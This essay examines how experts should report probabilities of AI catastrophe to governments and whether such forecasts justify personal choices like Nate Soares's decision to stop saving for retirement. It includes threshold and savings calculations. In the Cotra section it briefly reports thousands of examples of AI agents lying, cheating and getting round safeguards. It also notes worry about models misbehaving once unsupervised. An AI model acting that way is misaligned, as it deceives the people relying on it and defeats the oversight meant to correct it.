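In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote that update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The year in the scenario's title is therefore now close to a forecast. Readers who took it as one in 2025 still misunderstood what the scenario's authors believed at the time, even if the date turns out to be right.

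### Rudner, Jeffrey and the scientist's job

Philosophers were debating what scientists should tell decision-makers long before anyone estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a machine is stamping belt buckles correctly. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that an atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

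Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example was the claim that a batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus. A doctor who wants to give the vaccine to children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to give it to animals, so no single standard of acceptance suits both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report how probable the claim is, so that the doctor and the vet can each weigh that probability against what they stand to lose.

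Jeffrey's division of labour, like Fleisher's limits on endorsement, rules out advising a government from a working conviction. The adviser should report a probability instead, but which one seems to depend on who else the minister hears from. If she is collecting opinions from a varied panel, each member should give an independent impression, so that she can combine them without counting anyone's opinion twice. If she has only one adviser, she needs that person's all-things-considered credence, because she may not know that other experts disagree or how good they are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes a remark in which Hinton begins "If I were advising governments" and gives 10% over 20 years. He seems to have had the second situation in mind.

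An adviser inside government is often nearer to the second situation. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some governments listen only to other governments. When his institute presented research by independent groups such as METR alongside its own, foreign officials took that research more seriously than if those groups had come alone. That influence gives him reason to be careful about leaving the other side out of the probability he gives.

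Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's answer. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% must accept that 10% is the right probability, so she still has to decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough. Jeffrey could reply that she merely has a degree of confidence, without accepting any further hypothesis about it. This reply works well for vaccines, where a laboratory can test samples and anyone competent would reach much the same figure. It is weaker when one person's figure varies between 33% and 66% from day to day, as Christiano said his did, because that person has to choose which figure to report.

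### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They considered three ways to estimate such a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there have been no past extinctions of this kind. Astronomers can work out the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the asteroids they can see, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, and in a passage that Shendruk quotes, they say that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction risk more credible than anyone else's.

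A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one person thought the event a hundred times as likely as the other. A forecaster could therefore overstate every small risk for years and still rank near the top.

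Narayanan and Kapoor also had an objection that applies even if the forecasters are good. They argued that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons those people can examine, and that "experts feel that it's 10%" isn't such a reason. They were thinking of burdensome measures such as limits on releasing AI models openly.

However, a government that ignores these numbers still acts on assumptions about probability. If it rejects a measure that would be worth having at a risk of 5%, it is acting as though the risk were lower or the measure wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants the restriction should have to prove the case. Irving starts from much the same premise, that the basic debates are open and the figure isn't precise, but thinks developers should have to stop until they know more. The two sides differ here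 over who should bear the burden of proof, which a better estimate wouldn't settle.

Ajeya Cotra, who is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, partly took their side in 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and the defendant's shifty appearance even though both may be real evidence. Scientists likewise have strict standards for what counts as evidence, which makes them slower to reach conclusions than an ideal reasoner or some far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus formed.

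In return, people who began far apart can eventually agree. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended with median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would move forecasters who started at those numbers to 1.2% and 71%, still far apart. Evidence that is ten thousand times as likely would move them to 92% and over 99.9%. Scientists aim for evidence this strong. The rules of science also protect against bias and conflicts of interest, and outsiders can check whether a study followed the rules much more easily than whether its author is honest.

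Cotra fears that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI sensibly. But she also thinks the same standards have a serious chance of getting us killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early that year slowed experienced programmers down a little. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or switched tasks because they didn't want to risk working without AI.

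Cotra still sees a chance of a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards, whereas ten or fifteen years ago they had mostly speculation. Irving is gloomier and expects people to be arguing about how soon superintelligence will come until perhaps a week before somebody builds it. Cotra's hope looks reasonable for claims about what existing models do. It is weaker for claims about how models will behave once people can no longer supervise them, which is the question that worries Irving most.

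### When hedging changes the advice

In the meantime, an official can ask whether the experts' disagreement affects the decision in front of her. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a certain measure, *r* the share of that risk the measure would remove, and *c* its cost as a share of the loss at stake. The measure is worth having if

*r* × *p* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *r*.

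Suppose a precaution costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would and removes a fifth of the risk. It is then worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%.

An adviser who puts the risk at 50% from her own reading of the arguments should recommend the measure, since it would avoid 10% of the loss at a cost of 1%. Suppose she hedges by giving her own figure a fifth of the weight and the rest to colleagues who put the risk at 0.6%. If she averages the probabilities, she gets about 10%. The measure then avoids 2% of the loss, and she should still recommend it. If she averages the log odds instead, she gets 1.6%, and she should advise against the measure because it avoids only 0.32% of the loss.

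So the drop from 10% to 1.6% reverses the minister's decision, while the drop from 50% to 10% doesn't change it, even though newspapers would give that drop more attention. This also partly vindicates Rudner, because neither way of averaging is plainly correct, and an adviser who reports only the result may have made the minister's choice for her.

When extinction is at stake, a loss of 1% matters, because 1% of everyone alive is about 80 million people. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so even if superintelligent AI ended all death the day it arrived, it would take a delay of about 16 months to lose that many lives. Irving expects superintelligence to cure ageing, so on his view a delay would lose lives. Someone who also counts future generations would see those deaths as a far smaller share of what extinction would destroy. How to weigh these losses is for the minister and the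 public to decide, as Jeffrey wanted.

The invented measures below show how much depends on what she is considering.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays above | At 50% | At 10% | At 1.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must report dangerous incidents | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | yes | yes | yes |
| Companies must meet strict safety standards | 1% | 20% | 5% | yes | yes | no |
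| All countries pause for several years | 10% | 50% | 20% | yes | no | no |

The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a measure depends on the measure's burden relative to how much of the risk it removes. A pause of a few weeks might impose a hundredth of the burden of the safety standards, but if it also removed only a hundredth as much of the risk, it would have the same threshold of 5%.

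### What to tell the minister

An adviser could give her own number, as Irving and Hubinger did. This is honest, and it tells the minister something she couldn't get from a survey. But the minister then has to find out who disagrees and combine the opinions herself. If someone else in the room says 0.1%, she can't tell which of them has interpreted the evidence better.

A compromise estimate saves her that work and is usually the better choice for a sole adviser, but it hides both the disagreement and the method of averaging. Valentine suggests quoting a survey instead of giving a personal figure. That would be factually correct, but the minister could have looked it up.

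She could also give both numbers with labels, as Hinton once did. She could say, for example, "From the arguments alone I'd say 50%, but allowing for the views of colleagues I respect, I'd say 10%." This works better in a private briefing than in a post on X because, as Valentine warns, people who quote an estimate seldom include the careful explanation that came with it.

The remaining option is to recommend measures that make sense across the whole range. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Christiano ended a lecture in Toronto in November by doing this. He said that catastrophe was plausible enough to prepare for, whether people thought its probability was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry applies this to research on reading what AI systems are computing. If the risk is high, such research may give a warning, and if the risk is low, the research is one way to start finding that out. He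 says the odds should affect how much we spend on it but not whether we do it. He also cites Neel Nanda's caution that these methods may demonstrate misalignment, but that we learn little if they find none.

Officials who otherwise disagree can adopt such measures, but the measures may be far too weak. In the table, only incident reporting has a net benefit at all three probabilities. If the risk is 50%, reporting avoids a net 0.49% of the loss, while the long pause would avoid a net 15%. An adviser who believes the risk is 50% but recommends only what everybody can accept would give up nearly all the benefit she thinks is available. But if the risk is actually 1.6%, the pause would do more than ten times as much harm as good.

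She can combine the last two approaches by starting with the threshold: "This measure is worth its cost if you think the risk is above 5%." Then she can give her two labelled numbers and say which of her colleagues would put the risk below 5%. The minister can then see whether the dispute needs settling, and a critic who thinks all such probabilities are guesses can still check the costs.

This requires an adviser to estimate what the measure would achieve, as well as give a p(doom). Harford tells of a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the company would not have known what to build. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether a slowdown should restrict research, chips or the release of models, he said that all of them would probably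 help but that he had no ready answer. A minister who fully accepted his 50% would still need that answer before she could tell whether a particular pause was worth imposing.

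## Nate Soares and saving for retirement

Nate Soares has used a probability much like Irving's 50% to decide whether to save for retirement. He left Google in 2014 to join Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now its president. In October 2026 he told the podcast host Nicholas Thompson, "I do not save for retirement right now." He still has a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from Google, but said he hadn't paid into it for a decade.

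Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Thompson then asked Soares whether he saw a more than 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," and said that was how it looked to him. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable." TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) adds that Soares thinks people "could absolutely still stop this race" to the dangerous kind of AI.

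Soares relies on the same view of AI in his research, his policy advice and his private life. He thinks nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons, and he can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres that had a real chance of building one. People often say "how it looks to me" when reporting an independent impression, but Soares also acts on his. His co-author Yudkowsky would presumably agree with this approach, since he argues against deferring to other experts.

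Soares's unused Google 401(k) is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, because Americans can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. The relevant evidence is his general statement that he doesn't save for retirement. He stopped saving about ten years ago, so his estimate for the next ten years can't have been his original reason.

### Should a belief show up in someone's bank account?

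Peirce said that full belief is willingness to act on a claim in vital matters, and Soares meets that standard. If someone says the world will probably end soon but lives as if it won't, listeners have reason to wonder whether she means it. She might be repeating what her friends say or enjoying the attention. Giving up a pension is better evidence of sincerity than giving another interview, because it has a financial cost.

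But the absence of such a sacrifice is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 30% of people who sincerely expect a catastrophe stop saving, and that 2% of people who merely talk about one do. If the two groups are equally large, someone who stops saving is 15 times as likely to be sincere as insincere. Someone who keeps saving is still about 0.7 times as likely to be sincere as insincere (70% against 98%), so a listener learns very little from continued saving. Soares could also be sincere and still be wrong about the next ten years.

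Mowshowitz, who also thinks catastrophe is very likely, discusses this in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thinks it is fair to check whether people who say the world is *definitely* ending soon act on that belief. But he thinks much of normal life still makes sense for people who say it *might* end and nobody knows when, and that asking why they have a pension is just a gotcha. He especially dislikes it when a listener then decides to ignore the danger because nobody will stake everything on it. He also warns people against burning their bridges to satisfy critics who ask why they haven't.

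He says employees at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that planned American nuclear strategy, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But there was no nuclear war, and anyone who had skipped the payments had no savings from them in old age.

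### What a 6.7% yearly risk does to savings

To compare a risk of catastrophe with a return on savings, we need both as yearly rates. If the chance of dying within ten years is *P* and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10).

A *P* of 50% gives 6.7% a year, and a *P* of 15% gives 1.6%. These could be one researcher's numbers before and after she allows for her colleagues' doubts.

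Economists often treat a risk of death as a reason to be impatient. In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), for example, a worker discounts the future at a rate equal to her ordinary impatience plus her current risk of dying. Workers with a high risk of death therefore work less and spend more now.

Suppose savings earn 5% a year after inflation and are worth nothing to a saver who dies. At a 6.7% yearly risk of death, a dollar saved for a year is worth 98 cents on average (0.933 × 1.05). At a 1.6% risk, it is worth $1.03. Saving the dollar is therefore better than spending it at the lower risk, but not at the higher one. The break-even point is a yearly risk of 4.8%, or a 39% chance of dying within ten years.

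The Irish Times asked whether to invest in a pension if AI has a 10% chance of killing us all by 2030. By this test, its answer should have been yes, because even with that mistaken date the yearly risk is only about 3%. Soares had made a similar-sounding claim a year earlier, when RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025) reported him calling it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. That requires a risk of only about 3.8% a year over 18 years, which is low enough to keep saving.

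But a pension has to last much longer than ten years, and the risk may change over that time. If people get through the next decade because they have learned to control AI, or have stopped building it, the following decades may be much safer. The table shows the average value of a dollar saved today.

| Chance of dying from AI in the next ten years | After 10 years | After 30 years, if the yearly risk continues | After 30 years, if the risk ends after ten |
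| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $1.63 | $4.32 | $4.32 |
| 15% | $1.38 | $2.65 | $3.67 |
| 50% | $0.81 | $0.54 | $2.16 |

If p(doom) for the next ten years is 50%, a dollar saved for 30 years loses almost half its value on average if the danger continues after that, and more than doubles if it doesn't. Nobody can tell from a ten-year p(doom) which column to use. Soares says the race can still be stopped, and if a lasting treaty did stop it, the last column would be more accurate.

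### Money for the years one does live to see

An average also treats every dollar as equally useful, but money matters much more to someone who is old and poor. In *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, Tiarsmith (2026) replies to Soares by citing the average retired American's Social Security cheque of $2,095 a month, or about $25,100 a year.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar does half as much good for a person who spends twice as much. On that assumption, someone who spends $80,000 a year now and would have only that cheque in old age would get about 3.2 times as much good from an extra dollar in retirement as from one today. The 54 cents from the table would be worth as much to her as about $1.72 today, so she should save at least some money. If she spends only $40,000 now, the same calculation gives 86 cents, and she should spend the dollar unless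 she expects the risk to fall later. Each dollar she saves makes her less poor in old age, so the case for saving weakens as she saves more.

Tiarsmith also mentions that people who don't save give up their employer's contribution. If an employer matched savings dollar for dollar, the 54 cents would become $1.08, which is enough to justify saving even before considering poverty in old age.

All this assumes that a dollar will still buy roughly what it buys now. Elon Musk rejects that assumption for the opposite of Soares's reason. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk thinks AI will create so much abundance that savings won't matter. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) is also optimistic about AI and says she has bet on it through the shares in her index fund, but she doesn't think it can suspend the basic laws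 of economics.

Savings could instead become far more valuable. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which AI does the work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of those systems depends on how wealthy it was when they arrived. In that economy, a person with no savings might never get another chance to earn any.

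Savings can't become worth less than nothing, but they could become worth many times more. Suppose that, if people survive, there is a one-in-five chance that AI makes savings worthless, a one-in-five chance that it makes them five times as valuable, and otherwise no change. A saved dollar is then worth 1.6 times as much on average as in a normal future. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why uncertainty about what AI will do to money isn't by itself a reason to save less.

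The 5% return might not last either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates should be high, because people who expect AI to make everyone rich or kill them are less willing to save, so borrowers would have to pay them more. But real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either such AI was a long way off or the market was wrong. Someone much more worried than most investors doesn't get a higher return to make up for her risk of dying, which is a point in Soares's favour.

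### Mowshowitz's case for keeping a normal future open

Mowshowitz thinks people should save for retirement, setting aside most of what they would without AI. He would rather call it building up assets, since money also gives a person more influence over what happens next, whether or not she retires. He opposes taking on debt that one never expects to repay, except for a mortgage. Someone who borrows until 2033 doesn't gain much, because she still has to prepare to repay the loan then. Even if she is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone by 2050, she could easily be alive when the loan falls due.

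Soares thinks people get less out of living for the moment than they expect. It can be fun for a day or a month, but over several years it starts to feel empty, and they come to dread a future they haven't prepared for. He recommends doing the most important things on one's list early and otherwise living fairly normally. This advice is partly about temperament, and he admits that people differ.

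He also says that a mistake becomes hard to admit if its consequences are too dire. This is a drawback of Soares's consistency that the savings calculation leaves out. Debaters start to believe the side they have to argue for, and someone who has organised her finances around a forecast has one more reason not to give it up. The effect may be small for Soares, since learning that everyone would live ought to make up for having no pension, and his reputation depends far more on the forecast than his bank balance does.

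In November 2026, the LessWrong user Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether other readers had stopped saving because superintelligence now seemed closer. The first two people to reply thought stopping was a bad idea. One said that if AI is about to create a permanent underclass, people should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. The other had become more careful with money, and argued that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, in which she would have a whole life ahead of her.

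The numbers support that last argument better than one might expect. If the danger ends after those two years, a dollar saved for 30 years is worth 86 cents on average. To someone whose income would otherwise drop from $80,000 a year to a Social Security cheque, that dollar is worth about $2.75.

Saving also differs from stockpiling food. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* (2026) argues that preparation helps only if things go badly wrong but a prepared person can still cope. Savings could help then too, but they are most useful if nothing much happens.

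### Which choices can people take back?

The decision to save for retirement can usually be reversed. Mowshowitz says that emptying an American retirement account early takes about a week and costs a 10% penalty plus the tax due. After enough years, the tax advantages should outweigh the penalty. A commenter on tobyj's Effective Altruism Forum essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* lists less costly ways to withdraw the money, including taking one's own contributions out of some accounts without further tax. These accounts also offer protection in bankruptcy.

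Someone who doesn't save can change her mind too, but it costs her more. Suppose she had planned to save $10,000 a year for 30 years at a 5% return, which would give her about $664,000. If she skips the first ten years, she ends up with about $331,000. To catch up, she would have to save about $20,100 a year for the remaining twenty. A well-paid engineer who returns to industry could do that, but somebody on a modest salary would find it much harder.

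The essay's title is a slight exaggeration, because the people it describes were still paying something into their pensions. Tobyj recalls an alignment researcher saying in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum, because they all doubted they would need the money. Tobyj then wondered for weeks about his own contributions. At an event he organised in London in 2023, he asked guests to mark on a chart how long they thought advanced AI would take and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest cluster was around 25% in about 20 years, and the next largest was around 75% in about seven. Spread evenly over those years, the risks are about 1.4% and 18% a year, so the simple comparison with a 5% return would favour saving for the first group but not for the second.

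Readers of the essay were divided too. One regretted every contribution after Google released a new model, while several others said they were still paying in. One of them joked that people who work on preventing catastrophes could think of their pension as a performance bonus. That description fits Soares fairly well, since he says he is doing everything he can to stop the outcome that would make a pension pointless.

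Other choices are harder to reverse. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Josh Clymer, who was likely to drop out of Columbia University. He could probably return to his studies later, but a person who decides against having children because of AI may not be able to reconsider. Mowshowitz advises almost everyone who wants children to have them, since he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* compares AI with climate change, which many young people bring up when asked about having children, although it very likely won't end the world. People are receptive to claims that the end is near, so big decisions based on such claims deserve extra suspicion.

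### When the mistake falls on somebody else

If Soares is wrong about the next ten years, he will bear most of the cost of not saving for retirement. Marketplace also interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI. They weren't saving for their children to go to college because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans, which made a college fund seem absurd to them. The money helped pay for an extra holiday. Like everyone else Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution, they admitted that they could be wrong. If they were, the loans would fall to their children, who were eight and six and too young to judge the forecast.

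Children also change the savings calculation. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) distinguishes the risk of one's own death from the risk of human extinction. A parent who cares about her children has a reason to save even if she may die young, because they can inherit the money, but nobody can inherit it if everyone dies. She therefore has less reason to save under a 6.7% annual risk of extinction than under an equal risk of dying from heart disease. According to the paper's subtitle, acknowledging the risk of extinction also reduces people's incentive to prevent it. Soares acknowledges the risk but spends his time trying to prevent it.

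Family members who share savings may disagree about AI. If a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and her husband puts it at 1%, stopping their joint saving leaves him with less for retirement because of a forecast he rejects. She needs his agreement, or at least enough saved to cover his retirement if he turns out to be right. Mowshowitz similarly says that being ready for a normal future matters to the people who love you.

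Because the money is hers, she has the right to act on her independent impression, and others have little standing to object. But if allowing for other people's views makes her estimate more accurate, she has as much reason to use that estimate for her own pension as a minister has to use it for a law. She may have more reason, since she will be the one who is poor in old age if her impression was wrong.

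Policy also differs from private life in that a law can reduce the danger, whereas spending one's savings only adapts to it. This explains why someone can campaign against AI risk and still have a pension. By the threshold test, the strict safety standards the minister was considering were worth having if the probability of catastrophe was above 5%. On the simple calculation, it makes sense to stop saving only if the probability within ten years is above 39%. Someone who puts the probability at 15% should support the standards and keep paying into a pension, using the same probability for both decisions.

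Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a private choice about work, but it also brought warnings like Soares's to a much wider audience. Soares told Thompson that Coxon had contacted him a day or two before resigning, and that he had advised Coxon to consider organising his colleagues instead. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said.
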